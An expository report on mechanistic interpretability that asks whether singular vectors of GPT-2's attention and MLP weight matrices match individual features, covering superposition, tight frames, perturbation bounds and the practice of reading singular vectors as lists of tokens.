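# Do directions with large singular values in language-model weights correspond to individual features?

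## Singular vectors, features and superposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a non-negative number, the singular value, which sets how strongly the matrix maps the first direction to the second. A trained language model consists mostly of large matrices, so SVD is a natural way to analyse it. Several researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, have interpreted singular vectors as features, meaning properties of a text that the model represents and uses, such as that the text is in French. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) lists five earlier studies that rely on singular vectors matching features, and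 remarks that none of them had investigated in detail why or when this match occurs.

Finding features with SVD would be convenient because it needs only the model's weights. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that researchers must train on the model's internal activity. But the singular vectors on either side of a matrix are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so there can be no more of them than the space has dimensions. Language models appear to represent many more features than that, so singular vectors cannot match all of them. Some singular vectors might still match features, and a large singular value may or may not be a sign of a match.

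### The matrices inside a transformer

The example here is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257 and holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, according to the configuration in *Step 01*, a page of Modular's programming tutorial. Each block has an attention layer with 12 heads followed by an MLP layer.

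An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its query, key and value matrices are each 64 × 768, and its output matrix is 768 × 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that these matrices act only in pairs. The QK matrix is W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The score xᵀ W_QK y determines how strongly a token with residual vector x attends to an earlier token with residual vector y (leaving aside biases, a scaling factor and the normalisation before each layer). The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the attended token into the residual stream. The MLP layer works on each position separately. An input matrix maps the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and an output matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers.

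| Matrix in GPT-2 small | Shape | Maps | Non-zero singular values, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK matrix of one head | 768 × 768 | two residual vectors to an attention score | 64 |
| OV matrix of one head | 768 × 768 | attended token's residual vector to an addition elsewhere | 64 |
| MLP input matrix | 3,072 × 768 | residual stream to neurons | 768 |
| MLP output matrix | 768 × 3,072 | neurons to residual stream | 768 |

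The limit for a head is 64 because its QK and OV matrices each act through a 64-dimensional space.

None of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream has a special standing. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and have the same model, as Elhage and colleagues note in the 2021 framework. There is little point, then, in asking what coordinate 412 means, and researchers need some other way to pick out directions worth studying. SVD supplies one, because its directions turn along with the rotation. (They do depend on lengths and angles. If one stretched the space and compensated in the weights, the singular vectors would change.)

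### Read, scale, write

For a matrix W, the decomposition is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

where the v's are orthogonal unit vectors in the input space, the u's are orthogonal unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input x, this becomes

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σₖ(vₖ·x)uₖ

Each term takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result in the direction of u.

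The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (8, 6) and (−3, 4) has singular values 10 and 5. It multiplies an input's component along v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) by 10 and outputs the result along u₁ = (1, 0). It multiplies the component along v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) by 5 and outputs the result along u₂ = (0, 1). The input (1, 0) has a component of 0.8 along v₁, which becomes 8 along u₁, and −0.6 along v₂, which becomes −3 along u₂. The sum is (8, −3), the same result as ordinary matrix multiplication.

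Dropping the smaller term leaves the matrix with rows (8, 6) and (0, 0). No other single term comes closer to the original, and this one retains 100 of the 125 units of summed squared entries. People therefore look first at the top singular vectors (those with the largest singular values), which account for most of what the matrix does to an arbitrary input. This concerns only the size of the effect and does not imply that the top directions mean anything.

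The decomposition is not unique, in two ways that matter later. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so a singular vector has no preferred sign. And if two singular values are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane that their vectors span. If both values in the example were 10, the matrix would be a rotation times 10, and any two orthogonal input directions could be its input singular vectors.

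The same interpretation applies to an OV matrix, which reads along v at the attended token and writes along u at the attending token. A QK matrix produces a score instead of a vector, so it reads along both u and v. If x and y are the vectors at the attending and attended tokens, the score is the sum of the terms σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y). A term contributes a lot when x has a large component along uᵢ and y has a large component along vᵢ.

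### Features as directions

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tentatively defines features as properties of the input for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. It also considers two other definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature would admit mixtures such as "cat plus car", while limiting the word to properties that people can understand would exclude any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. Franco and colleagues add that a feature must have some functional role in the model. This report similarly defines a feature as a property of the input that the model represents and uses.

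To compare features with singular vectors one needs a further assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it, the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from architecture. Layers begin with a linear map, so a neuron can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. Some features seem to need a small subspace instead of a single direction (the days of the week, with their cyclic order, are the usual example), and the assumption stretches to cover them. It does not stretch to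 a property that the model stores in some thoroughly nonlinear way, and SVD of the weights would probably miss such a property.

### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a model represents more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. This causes interference. If a detector for feature i takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, it picks up feature i, but also an amount fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) from every other feature j whose direction is not orthogonal to wᵢ. The detector can therefore respond slightly even when feature i is absent.

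Shi and colleagues represent three features in a plane using unit vectors at 120° to one another, so that every pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, taking the dot product with each of the three vectors gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct value for each feature. But if all three features are equally present, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when none is present. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

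Small trained networks do learn such arrangements. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones an orthogonal axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These were ReLU networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real models.

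Superposition differs from rotation, though the two are easy to confuse. If two features lie along separate neuron axes and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features stay orthogonal and do not interfere. An orthogonal decomposition could in principle recover those two directions, but not the directions of the three features at 120°. If one singular vector coincided with a feature, the other would be perpendicular to it. That second vector would have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.87 with each of the two remaining features and match neither exactly.

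The conflict may be much milder in 768 dimensions than in two, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between any two of n directions in m dimensions, √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 10,000 features in GPT-2 small's residual stream, this is about 0.035. A trained model may not spread its features that evenly, but superposition alone does not force large overlaps, and a singular vector could lie very close to one feature while thousands of others share the space. Singular vectors also have to be orthogonal only within one matrix. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a QK matrix that has up to 64 pairs of singular vectors. That gives up to 9,216 pairs in all, and those from different heads need not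 be orthogonal.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" lie at opposite ends of an axis perpendicular to it. An orthogonal method might recover the plane and the axis, and so the two groups, without recovering the individual members of the triangle.

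### Three objects with singular vectors

Papers that call singular vectors "features" do not all decompose the same thing.

Some studies decompose a single weight matrix. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), for example, splits the matrices of MLP layers and reports that the pieces are interpretable. Only one side of each piece lies in the residual stream. The other side is a pattern over 3,072 neurons. Individual neurons have a special status there because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but SVD ignores that function.

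Work on attention heads usually decomposes a product of weight matrices, the QK or OV matrix. The product is preferable because one can change a head's query matrix and compensate in its key matrix without changing any attention score. This generally changes the singular vectors of both matrices but not those of their product. Multiplying matrices from different layers is also useful, since the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix shows how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one.

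The SVD can also be applied to a matrix of activations, whose rows are the model's residual vectors for, say, 10,000 tokens of text. Subtracting the mean of the rows and then taking the SVD is principal component analysis. Each squared singular value is proportional to the variance of the activations along its direction, so the top direction is the one along which they varied most on that text. A singular value of a weight matrix instead measures how much the matrix scales an input along the corresponding right singular vector v, however often such inputs occur. A direction can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so a finding about principal components does not transfer to weights without further argument.

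### Three questions, and what would answer them

The title question has three parts: whether any singular vector matches a feature, whether most do, and whether a large singular value indicates a match.

One well-tested case is enough to show that singular vectors can match individual features, but the tests differ in strength. The easiest test is to find the words or passages that go with a direction and see whether they share a theme. People find themes easily, so this test can mislead, and so can common measures of interpretability. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property off the activations, but as Franco and colleagues stress, this shows only that the information is there,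 not that the model uses it.

Stronger evidence comes from removing or strengthening the component of the activations along a singular vector and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the proposed meaning. If it does, the direction affects the model's behaviour, but it may still not be a single feature, because removing a blend of two features also changes behaviour. A good test therefore also checks that unrelated behaviour does not change.

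The most direct evidence that a singular vector corresponds to a known feature is a high absolute cosine similarity between the vector and the feature's direction. Researchers can read that direction from the parameters of a toy model, but in a real language model they have to estimate it with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. In a small toy model, a moderate similarity is not evidence of a match, because any vector in a 10-dimensional space has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 1/√10 (about 0.32) with some member of any set of 10 orthogonal directions. In 768 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.036.

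Selected examples cannot show whether most singular vectors match features. A study would have to test every singular vector of a matrix, or a random sample, and report the failures. It would also have to specify whether it measures the share of singular vectors that match a feature or the share of features that match a singular vector. The first could be high while the second is tiny, because a single head has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors. Franco and colleagues describe it as surprising both that any singular vector should align with a feature and that several features should align with different singular vectors of the same head. The second is possible only if those features are nearly orthogonal to each other.

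Testing whether large singular values mark individual features requires comparing the directions that have them with the rest. Finding that the top ten directions are meaningful would not show that size matters, because directions with smaller singular values might be just as meaningful. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that size is what matters. It compared the weight matrices of trained transformers with random matrices and found marked departures from randomness among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The singular vectors at both ends also overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations. This is evidence that directions with the smallest singular values contain learned structure, but not yet that they correspond to individual features.

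## What singular vectors can recover when features outnumber dimensions

The effect of superposition on SVD is easiest to see in a setting where everything else favours the method. Let W be a matrix with one column per feature, so that column wᵢ points in the direction of feature i and its length is the weight that the matrix gives to that feature. The encoder of a toy model is a matrix of this kind. Its output singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the frame operator,

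F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

which means that F rescales them without turning them. The scale factor, or eigenvalue, is the square of the singular value. The weight matrices of a language model are less convenient, because features can overlap on the input side as well as the output side, and nobody has a list of the features beforehand.

### How many directions there are

A matrix of rank r has r non-zero singular values, so it yields at most r pairs of singular vectors. If a language model represented 10,000 features in a 768-dimensional residual stream, the output singular vectors of one full-rank matrix could match at most 768 of them, or 7.7%. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs, so it could match at most 0.64%. These figures could at most double if some features point in exactly opposite directions, because a singular vector has no preferred sign and can match both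 features in such a pair.

The count leaves open whether the vectors that SVD does return are features. For that, orthogonality matters more.

### Two overlapping features

If two features have length 1 and are 60° apart, their dot product is ½. F multiplies their sum by 1.5 and their difference by 0.5, so these are its eigenvalues. The top singular vector points along the sum, 30° from each feature, and the second points along the difference, 60° from each. SVD therefore recovers the directions of the features' sum and difference, but neither feature itself.

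When two features have equal length, the singular vectors lie along their sum and difference whatever the angle between the features, so the problem does not fade as they approach a right angle. If the features are 88° apart, with a dot product of only 0.035, the top singular vector is still 44° from both.

Singular vectors can match features more closely when the features have unequal lengths. Suppose the two features at 60° have strengths (squared lengths) of 4 and 1. The eigenvalues are now about 4.3 and 0.7. The top vector is about 7° from the stronger feature, but the second is about 37° from the weaker one. Increasing the stronger feature's strength further would bring the top vector arbitrarily close to it. The second vector must stay perpendicular to the first, so it would approach the part of the weaker feature that is perpendicular to the stronger one, and never come closer than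 30° to the weaker feature itself.

When features are nearly orthogonal, that part is almost the whole feature, so a modest difference in strength is enough to bring the singular vectors close to the features. With strengths of 1.5 and 1, two features 88° apart lie about 4° and 6° from the two singular vectors. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the errors grow to about 17° and 19°, so even a small overlap matters when the strengths are close.

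### Ties

Three features of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to one another, give F = 1.5 × the identity matrix. The two singular values are therefore equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as singular vectors. A computer will still return one pair, but which pair depends on the algorithm and rounding errors.

Such a pair can look meaningful even though the SVD contains no information about where in the plane the features lie. The three features lie along lines 60° apart and the two singular vectors are 90° apart, so one of the vectors is within 15° of some feature however the pair is rotated. The absolute cosine similarity between that vector and the feature is at least 0.97, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the SVD had recovered the feature.

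A set of vectors is a tight frame if its frame operator is a multiple of the identity. Features that form a tight frame are isotropic, meaning that they are spread evenly across directions. If the vectors also all have length 1 and every pair has the same absolute dot product, they form an equiangular tight frame. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are exactly the arrangements that reach the Welch bound. This is a problem for SVD, because the packing that minimises the largest overlap between features also makes all the singular values equal and the singular vectors arbitrary.

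Individual features can still be detected in such a packing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged as an equiangular tight frame. They activate six features and take the dot product of the resulting vector with each of the 50 feature directions. Only the six active features give values above 6/7. They also prove that when features are active at random, a nearly tight frame with small overlaps allows this kind of detection with high probability for up to roughly d/log n active features, where n is the total number of features and d is the number of dimensions. Guaranteeing detection for every possible combination lowers this limit to the order of √d. A model that has learned suitable detectors can therefore use all 50 features, even though an SVD of the 25 × 50 matrix returns 25 equal singular values and an arbitrary set of axes.

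### Near-ties

Trained weights rarely have exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. For example, adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 5 turns its singular vectors by about 0.6°. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 9.9, the same change turns them by 22.5°.

A theorem that Wedin published in 1972 gives the general rule. Let A be a matrix and E a change to it. In the form that *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses, the theorem compares the space spanned by the top r singular vectors before and after the change, and bounds the sine of the largest angle between them:

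sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / Δ

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the change E, and Δ is the gap between the top r singular values of A and the remaining singular values of A + E. In the example with factors of 10 and 5, the bound is 0.01, which is almost exactly the true value. With factors of 10 and 9.9, the bound is 0.41 and the true value is 0.38.

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) states a version of the perturbation bound that needs only the original matrix's singular values, but it applies only when the change to the matrix is smaller than the gap between singular values. Identifying an individual singular vector requires a stronger condition than identifying the space spanned by the top r. Its singular value must be separated from both the next larger and next smaller ones, as a corollary in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional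 Statistics* (2016) requires. Several vectors with close singular values can therefore span a stable space even though none of them is stable individually.

These are upper bounds, so a small gap allows a large rotation but does not guarantee one. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound becomes loose or even uninformative once the gap falls below the noise level. For random noise, the paper proves a sharper bound, where the required gap grows roughly with the square root of the matrix's rank. This is encouraging for attention heads, which have low rank, but the changes training makes to a matrix are not random noise.

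Beren Millidge, co-author of an early study that read singular vectors of language-model weights as lists of words, reported that the 64 singular values of one OV matrix fell off roughly exponentially, and he saw none close enough together that he expected instability. The gaps are still small. If 64 values fell tenfold at a constant rate, neighbours would be about 3.6% apart, and for the 768 values of an MLP matrix the gap would be about 0.3%. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* applies the theorem to a weight matrix before and after a single training step, which suggests a practical test. If a direction changes completely between neighbouring checkpoints while the model behaves the same, it is a poor candidate for a feature.

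### Thousands of features at once

With many features, a short calculation shows what a singular value measures. Let u be an output singular vector of length 1 with singular value σ. Then Fu = σ²u, and taking the dot product of both sides with u gives

(u·w₁)² + (u·w₂)² + … + (u·wₙ)² = σ²

The squared singular value is the sum of the squared overlaps between the singular vector u and all the features, but it doesn't show how that sum is divided among them. A squared singular value of 21 could come from one feature of length about 4.6 that lies exactly along u, or from thousands of features that each overlap slightly with u.

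The second possibility arises when there are many unrelated features. Suppose 10,000 features of length 1 point in random directions in 768 dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, the squared singular values then run from about 6.8 to about 21.2, with an average of 10,000/768, or about 13.0. Dividing the largest by 10,000 and taking the square root gives the top singular vector's root-mean-square cosine similarity with the features, which is about 0.046, compared with 0.036 for a random direction. The top singular vector is thus only slightly closer to a typical feature than a random direction is. Even its best match among the 10,000 would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.18, or an angle of about 80°.

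A feature has to be considerably stronger than the others before the top singular vector points towards it. If one feature has a length of 2, the squared overlaps along its direction add up to about 4 + 13 = 17, where the 13 comes from the other features. Those other features alone reach a total of 21.2 along some other direction, so the top singular vector is almost unrelated to the strong feature. At a length of 3, the total along the strong feature's direction is about 22, and the top singular vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the feature, by the usual formula for a single strong direction added to a random matrix.

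Real features are not random, and a particular head or MLP layer may give weight to only a small share of them. SVD is more likely to recover individual features when a matrix handles fewer of them and weights them more unequally. But we can't infer from a large singular value alone that a matrix is like this, because many features together can also produce one.

### The shapes that toy models learn

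Whether features spread out evenly, form groups or differ in strength depends on training, and the first detailed evidence came from toy models. In their work of 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted to know what fraction of a dimension each feature received. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator how much the features together use its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores ½, and a feature that the model ignores scores 0.

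As features became sparser, these scores clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape. One would expect the scores to fall smoothly if the features were simply being squeezed closer together.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Eigenvalue of F, for features of length 1 | What SVD determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | the axis, and so both features up to sign |
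| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | the plane |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 | the three-dimensional space |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 | the plane |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 | the three-dimensional space |

The last two columns follow from the fact that all these shapes are tight frames. SVD can find the individual features only in the opposite pair.

Larger sets of features often split into several such shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, like the triangle and the opposite pair in the example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, which may be why the models tended to learn this arrangement.

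These shapes appeared when all features were equally important, equally sparse and independent. Elhage and colleagues expected real models to be less uniform, and also tested some variations. When they made one feature of a pentagon sparser, the pentagon at first bent, which gave the others more room. At roughly 2.5 times the sparsity of the others, the model abruptly dropped the sparse feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while those that always occurred together tended to be orthogonal, or to point in similar directions if there was no room for that.

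The last finding is of limited help for SVD. In one experiment, a model had to represent two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each set always occurring together. The model arranged each set as a nearly orthogonal basis of the same ten-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues suggested that, if real networks do something similar, principal component analysis might be justified on texts in which only one such set is active. But the weights contain both sets at once. Two complete orthonormal bases give F = 2 × the identity, so the singular values would again be tied, and an SVD of the weights would recover neither basis.

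In another experiment, some pairs of features that always occurred together collapsed into one direction as the features became denser. The model then represented only their sum. A singular vector along that sum would capture everything the model represented about the pair, even though a researcher might dismiss it as a blend of two features.

### Groups of features instead of single ones

In February 2026, Ivanov and colleagues proposed a theory of why these shapes arise. They start from the frame operator F and examine how each feature's squared length is divided among the eigenspaces of F. An eigenspace is the set of all directions that share one eigenvalue, and it can have one or more dimensions.

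In their example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, the coordinates are

- rock (½, √3/2, 0), paper (½, −√3/2, 0) and scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1) and tails (0, 0, −1)

The five outer products sum to a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. So F has one eigenspace for the hand game, with eigenvalue 1.5, and one for the coin, with eigenvalue 2. The order in which the features are listed doesn't affect this result. A table of the dot products between all pairs of features would also show the two groups, but only after someone had sorted its rows and columns.

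An SVD of this matrix returns the coin axis first, with a singular value of about 1.41. This vector matches both heads and tails exactly, up to sign. The next two vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the plane of the hand game, and both have a singular value of about 1.22. The coin comes first because its two features share one dimension, while the hand game's three features share two, and not because the coin is more important to the model. If rock, paper and scissors each had a length of 1.2, the singular values for their plane would be about 1.47, and the order would reverse.

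The dimensionalities of all features add up to at most the rank of W. By the main theorem, if they add up to exactly the rank, so that the model uses its capacity fully, then each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F. The proof uses an average of F's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of a feature's squared length in each eigenspace. The feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by this average. This is at most the squared length times the average of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, with the same weights, and these upper bounds add up to the rank over all features. If the dimensionalities also add up to the rank, every feature must therefore reach its upper bound, which happens only when the feature lies in a single eigenspace.

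Each of the two features at 60° has three quarters of its squared length in the direction with eigenvalue 1.5 and one quarter in the direction with eigenvalue 0.5. The average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, is 1.25, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The total is 1.6 out of a possible 2. Three features at 120° have a dimensionality of 2/3 each and reach the full total of 2.

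The theorem shows that a feature inside a single eigenspace is an eigenvector of F, but not that SVD will return that feature as a singular vector. When a plane has a single eigenvalue, every direction in it is an eigenvector. Rock is then a valid singular vector, but so is the direction halfway between rock and paper, and the decomposition doesn't determine which one is returned. A match is guaranteed only when the eigenspace is one-dimensional, and such an eigenspace can contain only one feature direction and its opposite.

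By the theorem, the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame there and are orthogonal to those in every other eigenspace. The eigenspaces therefore separate groups of features that do not interfere with each other. But an eigenspace can contain more than one such group. In an octahedron, the features form three opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. All three pairs have an eigenvalue of 2, so they share one three-dimensional eigenspace, and SVD cannot recover even the separate axes. The eigenvalue also does not determine the shape inside an eigenspace. Eight features of equal length have the same frame operator whether they are at the corners of a cube or a square antiprism. Ivanov and colleagues can classify the shapes, but their method requires the dot products between the features, so one has to know the features already.

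The assumption of full capacity, that the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, held approximately throughout 3,200 training runs on toy models with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and a wide range of sparsity. The agreement was slightly worse when features were very sparse, and some of them then spread over several eigenspaces. A further theorem limits the effect of a small shortfall. If a model uses at least 99% of its capacity, features that fall short of their own maximum by 10% or more can account for at most a tenth of the total. However, features in language models are probably very sparse, and the toy results were weakest under that condition.

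Nobody appears to have tested the theorem directly in a language model. Ivanov and colleagues verified full capacity only in toy models, and they acknowledge that no one has measured whether features in larger models settle into single eigenspaces. They point to indirect signs in the distribution of singular values in trained networks. They also note that their definitions apply to any weight matrix, but the interpretation depends on what the columns represent. The columns of a toy encoder are the features, while those of an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small are the output directions of 3,072 neurons. If each neuron responds to several features, the frame operator of that matrix describes the geometry of neurons rather than of features.

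In their review of related work, Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a 2025 report that weight matrices in models such as GPT-2 partly resemble equiangular tight frames. If the resemblance is close, SVD would be poorly suited to finding individual features, because the singular values would be nearly tied. But the resemblance need not hold for every matrix. A head that picks out a handful of features might have a few clearly separated singular values even if the residual stream as a whole is tightly packed with features.

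### Could a singular vector be a useful average?

Soon after Millidge's study appeared, a reader objected that SVD could never recover a dense packing of features because it returns too few vectors. The reader suggested searching instead for a larger set of directions, chosen so that a typical activation is a sum of only a few of them. Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders are based on this idea.

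Millidge agreed that SVD could not recover all the features packed into the space, but he gave two reasons it might still be useful. One was that nobody knows how much of the available room a network uses, so SVD might find a reasonable share of the directions that matter. The other was that if a network places features with similar meanings close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them.

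The second reply is right about some arrangements. If ten features have length 1 and every two of them have a dot product of 0.5, the eigenvalue along their average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with each feature. The other nine eigenvalues are all 0.5. SVD would clearly identify the common theme as the top direction, but it could not single out particular directions in the nine-dimensional space of differences between the features. If the dot products were 0.8, the average would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with each feature, and a researcher might well mistake it for a single feature.

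Singular vectors cannot recover a group's average direction when its members are spread evenly around zero. The directions for rock, paper and scissors, for example, add up to zero, so their average is zero too, and the same would be true of any regular polygon. In the toy models, features that rarely occur together tended to form such balanced shapes. Many features with related meanings probably also rarely occur together, since a word is seldom both "Monday" and "Tuesday". Whether singular vectors can recover groups of related features in a language model therefore depends on whether those features share a common component in addition to what distinguishes them. If they do, the top singular vectors may be good guides to broad topics but not to the individual features within them.

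## Reading singular vectors as lists of words

A quick way to interpret a singular vector is to look up the words most strongly associated with it. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2, and most of the top singular vectors gave lists of related words. They took this as fairly strong support for the idea that language models store features as directions, and suggested that SVD finds a number of the main ones. How well the result supports these claims depends on how much a list of related words reveals about the direction that produced it.

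### From a direction to a list

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final residual vector is that token's logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The same matrix can translate any direction u in the residual stream into a list of words. A token with row e gets the score e·u, and the tokens with the highest scores are those whose logits would increase most if the final residual vector moved along u.

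Researchers were translating weights into words before anyone combined the idea with SVD. Earlier work had covered the output weights of MLP neurons and small attention-only models. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to all the weights of a transformer, mainly using GPT-2 medium (24 blocks). In principle, translating the weights that read from the residual stream requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues used its transpose instead, because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top tokens from the usual inverse represented the vector poorly.

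They also split each head's OV matrix into pieces, each made from one column of the value matrix and one row of the output matrix. These pieces are partly arbitrary, for the same reason that the singular vectors of separate query and key matrices are. The SVD of the OV matrix avoids this problem. For MLP layers, Millidge and Black preferred SVD because most of the lists seemed to mix several topics when they tried the earlier method on individual neurons. Their own procedure has four steps.

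1. Take the OV matrix of one head, or the input or output matrix of one MLP layer, and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These are the v's for an MLP input matrix and the u's for an MLP output matrix, while an OV matrix has both kinds.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Read the tokens with the highest scores. Because a singular vector has no preferred sign, the tokens with the lowest scores form a second list.

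### What Millidge and Black found

One head in block 22, near the end of GPT-2 medium, gave lists of words about reading and media. Its second singular vector favoured words related to writing, its third and fourth favoured words related to recordings, and its seventh favoured words related to social media, especially Twitter. Other heads were less uniform. One had mostly vectors about places but also one about computer operating systems, and another had vectors about cold, rain, killing and dogs, with no common theme. Some heads had several vectors whose lists had no recognisable topic. The MLP matrices covered more unrelated topics than the heads did, although each vector usually had a single topic.

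In the later blocks, Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors to be interpretable. For a more careful count, they spent about six hours labelling the top 40 vectors of each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand, 960 in total. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that clearly mixed themes. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to label many more vectors, with one prompt to find the common theme of a list and another to check whether the proposed theme was correct.

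| | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | MLP input | MLP input and output |
| Vectors per matrix | top 40 | top 30 |
| Share interpretable, by depth | rises almost steadily | often rises from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| Share interpretable, by rank | low for the first vector, highest in the middle, then falling | about 70–80% throughout |

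The human and GPT-3 labels show similar patterns across depth but not across rank, which is the comparison that matters for singular values. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency and left it unresolved. The prompt's wording may explain some of it. One worked example in the prompt was a list of very common tokens, including "the", "and", "to" and "of", with the answer that most of them were prepositions. The first singular vector typically gives a list like this, so the example encouraged GPT-3 to accept what the human labellers rejected. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and the checking prompt caught only some of these. The human labels are therefore probably the better guide to the effect of rank, even though they depend on a subjective threshold.

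The lists became less readable further down the ranking. For MLP matrices, they were mostly unreadable by about the 100th vector out of 1,024, and for heads, they often began to degrade at around the 30th out of 64. Millidge and Black judged this by browsing the lists and did not count how many were readable. If they were right, readable lists generally go with larger singular values, except at the very top. An unreadable list does not prove that a vector has no meaning, though, because a feature such as a token's position in its sentence need not favour any particular words.

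### Common words at the top

The first singular vector of a GPT-2 head usually had the most common tokens at one end and the least common at the other. Much simpler models have a similar direction. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) applied SVD to several sets of Russian word vectors. In two of them, the first direction picked out function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. This direction was missing from models whose developers had filtered out such words before training. Davis Brown decomposed the weights of image-recognition networks and also found the top direction less interpretable than the others. In one network it responded to something like fur or hair, a texture common to many kinds of image.

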